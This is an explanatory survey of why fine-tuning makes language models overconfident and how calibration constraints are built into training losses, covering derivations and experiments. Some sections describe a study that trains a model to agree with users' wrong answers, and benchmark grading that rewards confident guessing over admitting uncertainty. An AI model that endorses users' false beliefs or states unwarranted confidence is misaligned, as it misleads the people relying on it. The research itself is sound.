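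One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the best models. The Brier score also rewards getting more answers right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of questions, compared with 70.5% for the volunteer. If each had stated that overall accuracy as the confidence in every answer, their Brier scores would have been 0.143 and 0.208. The model's actual confidences improved on this by 0.040 and the volunteer's by 0.103. The volunteer was therefore considerably better at judging which answers to trust, and the model reached a similar score by answering more questions correctly. A single volunteer is not enough to show that people in general have this advantage.

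ConfidenceBench didn't include the pretrained versions of these models, so its results can't show the effect of fine-tuning. The results also date quickly, because the OpenAI models it tested were from the GPT-5 generation and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out in the same month as the benchmark.

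## Why does fine-tuning make models overconfident?

Pretraining keeps a language model's probabilities close to the true frequencies, because log loss on fresh text rises when they drift away. Fine-tuning changes the data or the objective, and the model that scores best is then often more confident than it is accurate. For preference training and RLVR, we can derive this in a few steps, but the derivation doesn't predict how overconfident a model becomes in a real training run. For SFT, the evidence comes mainly from measurements. Models may also become overconfident because they learn to agree with users or because benchmarks reward guessing, but the evidence for these two explanations is much weaker.

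### Supervised fine-tuning on single labels

SFT minimises the same log loss as pretraining, but it can make a model overconfident because developers often fine-tune on a small set of questions and go through it several times. Suppose ten training questions look alike to the model, and A is the right answer to eight of them. On the first pass, the lowest loss comes from giving A a probability of 0.8 every time. After a few passes, the model can memorise each question's label and give it a probability near 1, which lowers the loss further. A still has only an 80% chance of being right on an eleventh question of the same kind, but nothing in the training loss now keeps the model's confidence at 0.8.

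Fine-tuning keeps pushing the model's confidence up even after it gets every training question right, because the loss on a question is $-\ln p$ for the correct label and reaches zero only at $p = 1$. Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and the first is correct. Doubling all the logits, which is the same as temperature scaling with $T = 0.5$, keeps the options in the same order but raises 0.8 to 0.977 and lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.02. If the change carries over to new questions, it also raises the model's confidence in the answers it gets wrong.

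How much fine-tuning harms calibration seems to depend on what the model knew beforehand. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, sorted the questions in OpenBookQA, a science dataset, into known and unknown, according to whether Llama3-8B answered them correctly in repeated attempts before fine-tuning. They then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known. The more known questions a set contained, the worse the model's calibration after fine-tuning, both on OpenBookQA's test questions and on two other datasets. Replacing just a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones made calibration somewhat worse.

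When the model trained on known questions, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. Accuracy and confidence rose together when it trained on unknown questions. By step 600, the model trained on known questions had an average confidence above 85% in both its right and wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions.

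The gradient of the log loss suggests why. If the model already gives the right option a probability of 0.8, each training step raises it further. If it gives 0.8 to a wrong option, each step lowers that probability, so training has to reduce the model's confidence before it can increase it. Wang and colleagues offer a similar intuitive explanation but don't prove it. The pattern itself is fairly solid, since it also appeared in three other models, on maths and medical questions, and when they updated all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on. It doesn't lead to an easy fix, because deleting a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on ARC-Challenge (harder school science) but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

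Their results for ordinary SFT of Llama3-8B also show how confident a fine-tuned model can become. The last column estimates the model's average confidence by adding its ECE to its accuracy. This sum equals the average confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

| Dataset | Training questions | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Accuracy + ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 84.8 | 11.2 | 96.0 |
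| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 81.4 | 16.5 | 97.9 |
| WinoGrande, small | 580 | 78.0 | 20.5 | 98.5 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,258 | 84.5 | 14.8 | 99.3 |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 90.1 | 9.5 | 99.6 |

The model ended up nearly certain of its answers on every dataset, so ECE varies mostly with the error rate. The clearest example is WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, because its two versions share a test set. Training on the version with four times as much data reduced ECE from 20.5% to 14.8%, but only because the model became more accurate. Some of the certainty probably predates this training, because the starting model had already been through Meta's instruction tuning.

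SFT doesn't always make models overconfident. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, and ECE fell from 29.9% to 7.4% for the smallest model and from 16.8% to 6.0% for the largest. These models started out extremely overconfident, so they had a lot of room to improve. The fine-tuned versions also answered without writing out any reasoning, which by itself may have lowered their confidence. Repeated training on single labels does produce overconfidence in some well-measured cases, but the outcome depends on the starting model, the data and how long training continues.

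### Preference training magnifies small majorities

In RLHF, a reward model assigns each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, and training looks for the distribution $\pi$ over answers with the highest average reward. To stop the model from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty for its KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

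The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model. At the best $\pi$, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$, which is $r(y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta$, must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

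where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The rewards come from human comparisons. The usual reward model assumes that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with odds of $e^{r(1)-r(2)}$. If 60% of people prefer answer 1, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the rewards differ by $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$. Suppose the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, and $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting. The trained model's odds are then

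$$\frac{\pi^*(1)}{\pi^*(2)} = e^{0.405/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

and it gives answer 1 about 98% of the time. A 60% majority has become near-unanimity. Even a 52% majority would become 69%. With $\beta = 1$ the model would reproduce the 60 to 40 split, but only because the reference model was even. If the reference model had favoured answer 1 by 80 to 20, the result would be 86%.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces this bias to the KL penalty and calls its extreme case preference collapse. The proof applies to the optimum, but real training stops before reaching it and uses an imperfect reward model, so actual models may collapse less or in a different direction.

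DPO leads to the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ expresses each reward through the model's own probabilities, and $Z$ cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. For a preferred answer $w$ and a rejected answer $l$, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

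where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. If the same pair appears many times with judgements split 60 to 40, the loss is lowest at the same odds of 58. But if each pair has only one judgement, the loss can always fall further by making the preferred answer even more likely relative to the other. As in SFT, a model that can memorise its training pairs has no finite point at which to stop.

The loss also depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose both answers start at 0.2. Moving them to 0.058 and 0.001 produces the desired odds of 58, but leaves 94% of the probability on answers that nobody compared. DPO therefore does very little to control an answer's absolute probability, which is what matters for calibration.

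The discussion so far concerns which of two responses people prefer, but researchers usually measure calibration on questions with options A to D. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose that the collapse spreads to these questions. A model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses would also put nearly all of it on one of four letters, whether or not that letter is right. The preference-trained models they tested had ECEs between 14.2% and 20.1%.

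These figures show that the models were overconfident, but not that preference collapse caused it. A direct test would vary $\beta$, or the size of the majorities in the training data, and measure whether confidence on multiple-choice questions changes accordingly. The earlier evidence is compatible with preference collapse as a cause. Zephyr's confidence jumped during DPO, and Kadavath and colleagues could largely correct the calibration of an RLHF model with a single temperature, as one would expect if training had sharpened all its probabilities by a similar amount. GPT-4's exam results hardly changed, though, so if collapse was responsible there, the model must usually have collapsed onto the option it already favoured. It is a reasonable hypothesis that the effects of collapse spread to multiple-choice questions, but the overconfidence could have other causes, such as the SFT that usually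 comes first.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model faces many questions that it can't tell apart, and A is right for 60% of them, B for 30% and C for 10%. Its expected reward is

$$0.6\,p_A + 0.3\,p_B + 0.1\,p_C$$

Suppose answers A, B and C are correct 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is linear in the probabilities it gives the answers. Moving 0.01 of probability from B to A adds 0.003 to the expected reward, however likely the model already is to answer A, so the best policy is to answer A every time. The model is then 100% confident but right only 60% of the time. With log loss, the benefit of adding probability to an answer shrinks as that probability grows, and the optimum is to give A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and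 0.1.

A KL penalty reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. The formula for $\pi^*$ applies here too, with the chance of being right as the reward. If the reference model gives each answer the same probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives A a probability of 95%. Yaldiz and colleagues left the penalty out of their RLVR experiments, which they note has become common practice.

Ma and colleagues prove a related result for a single question, treating each complete response, reasoning included, as one option. Unless training also rewards variety, a model that puts all its probability on one correct response is optimal. They conclude that every optimal model does this, which is slightly too strong, because when several responses are correct, any mixture of them also earns the full reward. A model that is certain of an answer that is always right is not overconfident. It becomes overconfident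 when it carries that certainty over to questions it gets wrong, or when it can't distinguish the questions, as in the example with A, B and C.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm Ma and colleagues used, shows how the pressure works in practice. It samples a group of responses to each question and scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If six of eight responses are right, each right one scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, and training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight give the same wrong answer, every reward equals the average, so the question provides no correction and the model can stay confidently wrong.

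The measured changes are in the direction the theory predicts. Besides the rise in average confidence, Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's confidence varied less from one answer to another during GRPO, with its variance falling from 0.006 to about 0.001.

### Confidence after a chain of reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final answer token measures something narrower than one might expect. The total probability of answer A is a sum over all the chains of reasoning $r$ that the model might write:

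$$p(A \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(A \mid x, r)$$

If seven in ten of a model's reasoning chains conclude with A and the rest with B, its overall probability of answering A is about 0.7. But once the model has written a chain that concludes with A, the probability of the token "A" may be close to 1.

Yaldiz and colleagues found this in three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, before applying any RLVR themselves. They sampled 64 responses per question on CommonsenseQA and on a dataset of prompts to classify as safe or unsafe. The answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and dataset.

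They then replaced the reasoning in a response with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases and still gave it a probability close to 1. They conclude that the answer token only extracts the conclusion of the reasoning, and that its probability doesn't measure how likely that conclusion is to be right. The swap is good evidence that the token depends almost entirely on the preceding text. It doesn't show whether the reasoning contains signs of doubt that a better measure could detect, and the experiment covered only one model family.

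This also explains why RLVR didn't correct the existing overconfidence. RLVR can only make some of the model's sampled responses more likely than others, and hardly any of them had moderate confidence. In the smallest model, GRPO raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 67.5% to 73.7% and lowered ECE from 29.9% to 24.4%. ECE fell by about as much as accuracy rose, so average confidence stayed at about 97% or 98%. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, by contrast, RLVR made overconfidence worse. Methods that change the reward or treat the answer token separately are designed to avoid this problem.

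### Rewards for agreeing with the user

People who compare answers may prefer the one that agrees with them, so a model trained on their judgements can become sycophantic, endorsing what users believe even when it is wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list sycophancy among the reasons post-training harms calibration, since a sycophantic model may adjust its confidence to the user's beliefs.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether the damage extends to questions on which the user has expressed no opinion. Sahoo left one copy of Qwen3-8B unchanged, trained a second with SFT on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers, and trained a third with 750 steps of GRPO on prompts that contained a wrong answer. The GRPO reward was +1 for agreeing with the wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging. Sahoo then measured the probabilities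 each copy assigned to options A to D on 1,000 MMLU questions from five subjects.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | ECE (95% interval) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.097 (0.075–0.126) | 55.6% |
| SFT on correct answers | 0.099 (0.081–0.130) | 53.9% |
| GRPO for agreeing with wrong answers | 0.103 (0.082–0.135) | 54.9% |

The sycophantic version had the highest ECE, but the differences from the untrained model (p = 0.38) and the SFT model (p = 0.41) were tiny. Neither was statistically significant, although the paper's title refers to a "collapse".

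Even a clear increase would have been hard to interpret, because the reward also included up to 0.5 for confident wording. Sahoo suggests that the training was too weak, since Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answer in two of three prompts sampled beforehand. That may be right, but testing it would require an experiment with stronger training. After matrix scaling, the sycophantic version's ECE was 0.042 and the SFT version's was 0.037. Sahoo reads this difference as a sign of lasting damage, but the untrained version's ECE was higher still after the same correction, at 0.060, so the evidence isn't convincing. The idea that sycophancy damages calibration in general remains a conjecture.

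The chat format may contribute more to overconfidence than models' tendency to agree with users. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user provides it.

### Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way researchers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, guessing a random date for an unknown birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

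OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the same work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model's accuracy was two points higher, although it made almost three times as many mistakes. If each correct answer added a point and each mistake subtracted one, the older model would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

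Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Someone with a probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a mistake costs three points, and it pays to answer only when one is more than 75% sure.

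In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a variant of this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, and GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%. Kalai and colleagues then stated in each question how much credit abstaining would earn. They converted the scores to a scale on which a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero and a mistake loses points. When abstaining earned half credit, equivalent to a one-point penalty for mistakes, the safeguard raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. When abstaining earned 75% or 90% credit, equivalent to penalties of three or nine points, all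 four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. The models guessed too often even when told what abstaining was worth, which is overconfidence in behaviour rather than in token probabilities.

The argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't directly explain why their probabilities are too high, because a model could guess and still attach a confidence of 20% to the guess without losing points. It also doesn't explain why calibration gets worse on multiple-choice tests where models can't abstain. The link between grading and overconfidence is closest in RLVR, where the same right-or-wrong grading serves as the training reward and the linear-reward argument applies. Otherwise, grading can affect models only through developers, who choose data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores. OpenAI itself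 says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

Some loss of calibration is desirable. If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, a pretrained model may spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, which makes it perfectly calibrated but means its answer is almost always wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that, for arbitrary facts, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate is roughly at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. A fine-tuned model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". Its probabilities then no longer match the distribution of the text, but its confidence in the answers it does give can still be accurate.

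The experiments with stated credit for abstaining changed the instructions and the scoring, but not the training. Measuring how much benchmark grading contributes to overconfidence would require developing the same model twice, once under each kind of grading, and comparing the calibration of the two versions.

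## How is a calibration requirement turned into a training loss?

Most fine-tuning does little to keep a model calibrated. Developers who want calibration usually state it as a constraint, such as an ECE below some limit, and add a penalty to the training loss for violating it. Gradient descent can't lower ECE directly, so the penalty has to use a substitute, and the substitutes behave quite differently. For example, some that closely resemble ECE are lowest when the model assigns 100% confidence to every prediction.

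"Constraint alignment loss" describes this kind of penalty but isn't a standard name. It covers methods that add a calibration term to SFT, preference training or the reward in reinforcement learning. Related methods use the same idea for other purposes. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) penalises a model when its outputs don't occur with the required frequencies. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) shows that training on slightly softened labels approximates a penalty for a constraint on the logits.

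### Stating the constraint

Xiao and colleagues look for the most accurate model that is perfectly calibrated:

$$\max_\theta \ \text{ACC}(\pi_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{ECE}(\pi_\theta) = 0$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. No finite test can confirm that ECE is exactly zero. If a perfectly calibrated model gives eight answers with confidence 0.8, the fraction that are correct will differ from 0.8 by 0.12 on average, by chance. With 800 answers, the average difference is still 0.01.

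Sahoo proposes a looser constraint, which limits how much calibration may worsen during training:

$$\text{ECE}(\pi_\theta) \le \text{ECE}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \delta$$

If the reference model has an ECE of 0.02 and δ is 0.01, the trained model's ECE must stay at or below 0.03. This limit makes sense when the reference model is well calibrated, but if its ECE is already 0.2, the trained model can be just as badly calibrated. The constraint also requires labelled questions throughout training, which Sahoo suggests drawing from a separate factual benchmark at each checkpoint. Sahoo hasn't tested the proposal.

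The KL penalty in preference training already limits the drift in ECE, at least on paper. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) proves that

$$\text{ECE}(\pi_\theta) - \text{ECE}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le E_x\Bigl[2\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}\Bigr]$$

This bound is very loose. If the KL divergence is the same on every question, it has to stay below about 0.0003 to guarantee that ECE rises by no more than 0.05. At 0.125 the right-hand side reaches 1, the largest value ECE can take, so the bound guarantees nothing. Moving the probability of one option in a two-option question from 50% to 75% produces a divergence of 0.13. A developer therefore can't rely on an ordinary KL penalty to protect calibration.

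### A fixed weight

To handle a constraint by gradient descent, one moves it into the quantity to minimise. With a limit ε on ECE, this gives

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(\text{ECE} - \varepsilon)$$

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which sets the price of breaking the constraint. The task loss is usually log loss, because accuracy has no useful gradient either, and a differentiable substitute $L_{\text{cal}}$ takes the place of ECE. If λ stays the same throughout training, then λε is a constant and has no effect on the gradient. Dropping it leaves the form that most papers use:

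$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{cal}}$$

This loss no longer includes the limit ε, so it does not specify how well calibrated the model should be. The final ECE depends on the chosen λ.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed weights are the wrong default for any requirement that a model really has to meet. One reason is that the right λ may not exist. Suppose training could produce only three models:

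| Model | Task loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.60 | 0 |

If the limit on ECE is 0.10, B is the best permitted model, but no value of λ gives it the lowest total. A has the lowest total when λ is below 1, and C has the lowest when λ is above 1. When λ is 1, A and C tie at 0.60, while B has 0.62. This can't happen in convex problems, where the curve of best achievable trade-offs is also convex, but training a neural network is not a convex problem.

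A good λ is hard to guess, even where one exists, because the effect of a given value depends on the scales of the two losses. Xiao and colleagues set λ to 1, while Yaldiz and colleagues use 0.001 for a different calibration term. Calibration can also change erratically as λ increases. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B model with λ at 0, 0.4, 1 and 1.8, its ECE was 0.088, 0.154, 0.090 and 0.018. Only λ = 1.8 improved on the ECE at λ = 0, but accuracy was 44% at that setting, down from 83% at λ = 1.

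### Updating the weight during training

The alternative is to keep the limit and let λ change. After each step, or every few steps, one measures the constraint and updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{ECE} - \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

where η is a step size. With a limit of 0.05 and η = 10, a measured ECE of 0.12 raises λ by 0.7, and a measured ECE of 0.03 lowers it by 0.2. The penalty grows for as long as the model breaks the constraint and fades once the model satisfies it. A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0.

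Ramirez and colleagues compared a fixed penalty weight with an updated multiplier on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, the six largest raised it to 75% or more, and none gave 70%. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for updating the multiplier, and 15 of those runs gave 70%. Accuracy in those 15 runs was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable fixed weight, but each attempt requires a full training run.

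Learning the multiplier has worked less well with language models. Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, found that it was extremely sensitive to the learning rate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, say that methods that update the model and the multiplier together often fail to converge. Dhillon and colleagues instead used a logarithmic barrier, which for an ECE limit of $\varepsilon$ would be a penalty of roughly $-\mu \ln(\varepsilon - \text{ECE})$. For a given $\mu$, the penalty's gradient with respect to ECE is five times as large when ECE is 0.01 below the limit as when it is 0.05 below. Lowering $\mu$ during training makes the penalty negligible until ECE is very close to the limit.

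A fixed penalty weight doesn't guarantee any particular level of calibration. With a multiplier updated during training, the model meets a stated level on the data used to measure the constraint, if training converges. Neither method guarantees calibration on new questions. The constraint ECE = 0 is a poor target for a multiplier because measured ECE is never negative and almost never exactly zero. The multiplier would keep rising, even for a calibrated model, until the penalty outweighed the task loss. A small positive limit above the measurement noise avoids this.

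### What an average leaves free

ECE is an average over many answers, so a model can meet a limit on it and still do very badly on some of them. The same is true of any average constraint. Dhillon and colleagues contrast average constraints with uniform constraints, which must hold for every response, and chance constraints, which must hold for all but a small fraction of responses. A uniform constraint implies the average one, but not the reverse.

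In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) measured how much this matters by giving every training example its own multiplier. An example that keeps breaking its constraint gets a growing weight, while an easy one gets none. They compared per-example multipliers with a fixed penalty and with a single updated multiplier on three tasks: ranking search passages, deciding when to call a tool, and refusing unsafe requests. The table gives the average constraint value over the worst 5% of test examples. Lower is better, and the columns have different units.

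| Method | Ranking | Tool calling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 105 | 16 | 0.32 |
| Average constraint, one multiplier | 120 | 18 | 0.31 |
| One constraint and multiplier per example | 2.4 | 9.4 | 0.09 |

On the ranking task, they also tried a tighter average limit and a larger fixed penalty. The largest violations persisted under both, although the larger penalty reduced moderate ones. With per-example constraints, the main training objective improved on ranking and safety, and on tool calling the difference from the average constraint was within the noise.

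The method doesn't transfer directly to calibration, which was not among these tasks. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a model that is correctly 70% confident still has an error of 0.3 or 0.7 on each answer. Requiring a small error on every answer would require the model to be certain and right every time. Calibration only makes sense for groups of answers, so the closest equivalent is a separate ECE limit for each subject, with its own multiplier. Separate limits would catch a model that is underconfident on trivia and overconfident on law but looks calibrated when the subjects are pooled.

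### Why ECE needs a substitute

ECE is computed from confidence, accuracy and the assignment of answers to bins. *Meta-Calibration* (Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales, 2021) points out that only confidence is differentiable. A tiny change in the logits usually doesn't change any top answer or move any answer to a different bin, so accuracy and binning contribute no gradient. When a change does move an answer across a bin edge, or turns a wrong top answer into a right one, ECE jumps.

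One could ignore the jumps and differentiate only the confidences within each bin. If a bin is overconfident, this lowers all its confidences at the same rate, including those of the right answers. The method also works poorly with the small batches used in language model training. When 8 or 32 answers are spread over ten bins, each bin has only a few, so its measured accuracy is mostly noise.

Soft bins remove the sharp edges by letting each answer belong partly to several bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the weight of an answer with confidence $c$ in the bin with centre $m_b$ as

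$$u_b(c) = \frac{e^{-(c - m_b)^2/\tau}}{\sum_{b'} e^{-(c - m_{b'})^2/\tau}}$$

If the bin centres are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and τ is 0.01, an answer with confidence 0.72 counts 52% towards the bin centred on 0.75, 35% towards 0.65, 10% towards 0.85 and 3% towards 0.55. With τ = 0.001, it counts 98% towards 0.75, almost as it would with ordinary bins. Bohdal and colleagues also smooth the accuracy, replacing the top answer's right-or-wrong score with a smooth version of the correct option's rank, which changes gradually as that option's logit approaches the others.

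Kernel measures do without bins and compare answers in pairs. *ESD* (2023) describes the best-known one, maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), which can be written as

$$\text{MMCE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(y_i - p_i)(y_j - p_j)\,k(p_i, p_j)$$

The kernel $k$ is 1 when two confidences are equal and shrinks as they move apart. If the model is wrong on two answers given with 0.9 confidence, the pair contributes 0.81. If it is right on one and wrong on the other, the pair contributes −0.09. For a calibrated model, the contributions from pairs of different answers average to zero.

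Another option is to estimate each bin's accuracy first and then treat it as a fixed target. Xiao and colleagues sort the training questions into bins by confidence and compute the share of right answers in each bin. They penalise the squared distance between the model's confidence and that share, and recompute the shares after each pass through the data. In the running example of 100 answers, the 60 given with a confidence of 0.9 would all have a target of 0.75. The gradient passes only through the model's confidence, so it doesn't matter that bins and accuracy have no gradient.

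The simplest substitute is a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, which is computed on each answer separately and so needs no bins or pairs. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) describes a trade-off between binned ECE, which gives stable but biased estimates, and scores for single answers, which have little bias but a lot of noise. Soft bins are a compromise between the two.

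### Absolute error rewards overconfidence

An even simpler candidate penalty for miscalibration is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, $|c - y|$. Its average is never lower than ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin but not in an average of absolute values. Lowering this average therefore lowers an upper bound on ECE, but may not lower ECE itself.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model gives it confidence $c$. The expected absolute error is

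$$0.7(1 - c) + 0.3c = 0.7 - 0.4c$$

which is lowest at $c = 1$. The expected squared error, $(c - 0.7)^2 + 0.21$, is lowest at $c = 0.7$, because squared error is a proper score. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, works through the same case for squared error and log loss. The table adds absolute error and the ECE of a large set of such answers.

| Confidence | ECE | Absolute error | Squared error | Log loss |
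|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

If a model is right 70% of the time, raising its confidence from 0.7 to 1.0 lowers the absolute error from 0.42 to 0.30 but raises ECE from 0 to 0.3. The absolute error never falls below ECE, so it is an upper bound, but training on it would make a calibrated model completely overconfident. Before using a loss to improve calibration, it is therefore necessary to check both that it is an upper bound on ECE and that it is lowest when the model is calibrated.

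Sahoo suggests adding this absolute-error penalty to the reward in RLHF, on the grounds that it is lowest when confidence matches the outcome. That is true of each answer once the outcome is known, but the model's confidence has to be set beforehand. For any answer that is more likely right than wrong, the expected penalty is lowest at 100% confidence.

Small batches can cause the same problem. If a bin contains one answer, its accuracy is 0 or 1, and it contributes its absolute error to ECE. With several answers in the bin, the expected penalty is lowest when the confidence equals the median of the distribution of the bin's accuracy. For answers with a 70% chance of being right, this median is 1 with one answer in the bin and 0.75 with eight, and it approaches 0.7 as the bin fills up. A batch-level ECE penalty therefore needs well-filled bins, even if the bins are soft. MMCE is safer here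 because, when no two confidences in a batch are similar, only the terms that pair an answer with itself remain in the sum, and these are squared errors.

### Why the task loss has to stay

A model trained only on a calibration term can satisfy it by guessing. If it gives each of four options a probability of 25% on every question, it is right about a quarter of the time and has an ECE of zero. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training four models on their calibration term without the task loss. ECE fell to 0.013 or less in all four, but the models lost useful knowledge, with accuracy falling from between 43% and 63% to between 23% and 28%.

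The task loss prevents this because it falls when the model gives more probability to correct answers. The Brier score also partly prevents it, since it rewards confidences that separate right answers from wrong ones. But if the model chooses an answer and states a separate confidence in it, it could get a perfect Brier score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence every time. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) avoids this problem with a reward of $2p - p^2$ for a right answer with stated confidence $p$, and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. This equals one point for being right, minus the squared error of the confidence.

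### Is a proper score enough?

The case for using a proper score instead of an ECE penalty is fairly strong. A proper score can be computed on a single answer, and its expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability that the answer is correct. Unlike an ECE penalty, it also favours confidences that help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

SFT already minimises a proper score, cross-entropy (log loss), yet the resulting models are often overconfident. A proper score is lowest at the true probability *on average over new questions*, but once a model has memorised its training questions, certainty gives the lowest log loss and Brier score on them. An ECE penalty on the same questions does no better, because a model that gets them all right with 100% confidence has an ECE of zero. Bohdal and colleagues expected an extra ECE term in the training loss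 to be unhelpful for this reason.

One approach uses an inner loop to train the model with cross-entropy and an outer loop to adjust how much the training labels are softened. The outer loop aims to reduce a differentiable version of expected calibration error (ECE) on questions the inner loop doesn't use. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also uses two levels for language models, with one objective to reduce overconfidence and another to preserve task performance.

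The reply is much weaker against adding a proper score to preference training or RLVR. As *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains, DPO fits the probability that people prefer one answer to another. DPO's loss is therefore a log loss, but users need the probability that an answer is right. The right-or-wrong reward in RLVR isn't a proper score for confidence. A Brier or log-loss term on whether the answer is right would add an incentive that both kinds of training lack.

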